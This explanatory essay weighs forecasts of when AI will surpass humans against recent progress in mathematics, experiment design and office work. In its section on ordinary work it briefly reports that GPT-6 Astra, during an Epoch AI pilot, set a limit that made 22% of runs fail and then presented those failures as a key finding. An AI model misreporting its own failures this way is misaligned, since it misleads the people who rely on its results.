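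The group's earlier revisions are a reason to take it seriously. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known member, moved his median date for AI that is better than the best engineers at AI companies later, to 2029, partly because progress had been slightly slower than he expected, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on AI 2027. By April 2026 he had moved his date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August, before the large change in November. People who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier, whereas Musk has almost always moved his single-human date later since March 2024.

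The group also has an interest in a near date, because it wants companies to pause AI development and a near date makes a pause more urgent. But it already wanted caution in 2025, when it published later dates.

Another group, Sentinel, whose forecasters watch for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The "as soon as next year" in the article's headline is the early end of what experts expect for superintelligent AI, not Sentinel's central date.

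### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026, it asked them when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

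Those dates apply only if the event happens this century, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. The experts put the conditional chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the overall chances:

0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039,

0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and

0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065.

The date by which the chance reaches 50% is therefore about 2057, not 2050. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. A single median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's earlier answers came from disagreement among experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

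The panel answered a question close to Musk's forecast, though it never forecast the date of his event. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. If AI surpassed the sum of human intelligence by 2031, it would very likely rank at 10 by 2040. On average, the experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and the superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

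### Easier and harder events

| Forecast | Event | Date | Probability | Compared with AI beating any group of people at any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2026 | Most intellectual capacity inside data centers | End of 2028 | Possible, no figure | Easier if capacity means quantity |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats very good professionals in every desk occupation | 2050 | 50%, if it happens this century | Much easier |
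| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | 50%, if it happens this century | Much easier |
| Musk, June 2026 | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 | "Probably" | The same, if he meant ability |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | More likely than not | Much easier, since it covers one field |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35 to 65% | Somewhat easier |
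| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Central estimate | Probably easier |

If Musk meant ability, then his event can't happen without the panel's happening too, apart from the panel's conditions about price and sale. For example, AI that beats any group of people at any task also beats a very good accountant at accounting. Musk's event is harder and his deadline is earlier, so an expert who gives the panel's event a 20% chance by 2039 must, to be consistent, give Musk's a good deal less than 20% by 2031. But someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's numbers could easily think Musk's date too late. Once AI outperforms every top expert, companies need only run enough copies of it to exceed all humans combined, and three years is a long time to do that.

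If Musk meant compute or work done, his milestone could come before the panel's. AI could do more useful work in a year than everyone on Earth and still negotiate worse than a good lawyer. Musk would then be right, but the panel's milestone wouldn't have been reached. An expert could therefore agree with Musk about 2031 and still expect the panel's milestone in 2050.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

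The panel's dates would deserve more weight if similar forecasters had recently been accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd writes about AI and is on the panel, so the forecasts he assessed included his own.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
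| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd, 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters, 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters, 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters, $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
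| AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem | AI researchers, about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd had been more optimistic than most about both test scores, but his forecasts were still far too low. He found that, for the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had overestimated the pace of progress, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

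Forecasters did better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so AI's progress looks smaller if the sum of intelligence is measured by work done.

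AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression to Todd's. By September, five well-known predictions had been graded, and four had proved too early. Those four included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. However, the site covers the most publicized predictions, which often attract attention because their dates are surprisingly near. Todd looked mainly at surveys, which also include more cautious people.

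Both findings count against Musk's dates. He had to push back his date for AI to surpass a single human even though AI improved faster than nearly everybody expected over the 18 months that Todd studied, so slow progress in the industry doesn't explain the delay.

But the size of the error matters as well as its direction. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 30 years for AI to solve a problem like those in the last row of the table. It took 21 months, so their estimate was too long by a factor of 17. Musk's estimate for AI smarter than any single human was 21 months, counted from March 2024. By December 2026, 33 months had passed, about 1.6 times his estimate, and AI had still not reached that level. If it does so before June 2029, his estimate will have been too short by less than a factor of three, which is within Todd's rule for company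 leaders. The comparison favors Musk because mathematics is where AI has surprised people most.

Under the same rule, the June post's forecast of about four and a half years would become a range of four and a half to 13 and a half years, or from the end of 2030 to the end of 2039. Todd based his rule on much shorter forecasts. Over a decade, there is more time both for AI to speed up its own development and for shortages of chips or electricity to slow it down.

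Another way to measure the speed of AI progress is to compare it with the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70 to 90%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the pace this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. If that pace held, superintelligence would still arrive before Musk's window. However, they expected progress to slow because compute and research staff would grow less quickly, unless AI took over enough of the research to compensate.

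### Mathematics and the choice of experiments

Mathematics is the field where AI came closest to outdoing humanity as a whole. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. That month OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

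Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt made one of the few correct predictions in July 2025, but Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus was right about Musk's earlier date, the end of 2025.

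These proofs bear more directly on Musk's June forecast than a high exam score would, because an exam compares AI only with individual candidates. Mathematicians around the world had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 without proving it, and on that one problem AI added something their combined effort had not. But a proof, like Steiner's riddle, needs only one solver, so AI didn't have to replace the whole profession.

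The method may not carry over to other fields. An AI system can try a huge number of approaches to a proof and discard the failures because a computer can check each line, but nobody can check a business strategy or a peace treaty that way. The method may carry over to physics next, though. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

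In October, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tested a different skill, deciding which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran every experiment. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts, the model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they had caught up with the best human attempts only about four months before Opus 5.5.

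*TasteVal* is good evidence for the AI Futures Project's forecast, because choosing experiments well is a large part of what AI researchers do. It is weaker evidence for Musk's, because two dozen experts are a small sample of one profession and using compute efficiently is only one part of research. The paper is relevant to his date mainly if better research by AI leads to AI that is better at everything else.

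### Ordinary work

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. In October, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each piece of work against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

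They explain that 65% is a failure because somebody has to find and fix the other 35%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and stuck with their first attempts. Two Claude models did reach the standard of an outside contractor when they analyzed a data center.

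The result "none on any task" understates what AI can do. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and the staff had begun to leave it to AI. If tasks are removed from a test once AI masters them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails.

AI could also pass tasks like these quite suddenly. If a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one with probability *p* independently of the others, it meets them all with probability *p*¹⁰:

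| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 65% to 82% therefore makes little visible difference, while going from 82% to 95% would let AI do most of the tasks unaided. Real requirements aren't independent, and the ones models still miss are probably the hardest, so the last few percentage points may take much longer than the table suggests.

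Two other tests show a similar pattern. On the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The same proportional increase again would bring it to 100%, but no test score can keep multiplying as it nears the maximum. The tasks in AA-Briefcase imitate several weeks of office work spread over thousands of messages and files. The same model scored highest on that test but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Anthropic has since released better models, so both figures are somewhat out of date.

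Mathematics offers a sharp contrast. In OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, Greg Burnham, who co-wrote Epoch AI's October report, describes the end of one era and the start of another. His judgment there and the report's can both be correct. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that it is brilliant at some things and surprisingly poor at others.

How much AI's uneven abilities matter depends on what Musk meant. If he meant that AI will do everything better than people, as he told The Economist, the forecast can't come true until AI surpasses people in its weakest field, and Epoch AI's test is better evidence of how close that is than the Riemann hypothesis is. If he meant the total amount of useful thinking, AI could make up for its weaknesses by doing far more of what it does well. Its success in mathematics would then matter more, though work that a human has to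 correct shouldn't count in full.

None of these tests compares AI with a large organization. Epoch AI compared it with one employee at a time, and even *TasteVal* compared it with the best of only 24 people. A better test of the forecast about all humans combined would be whether a company staffed only by AI could design and make advanced chips more cheaply than the thousands of specialists who do it now.
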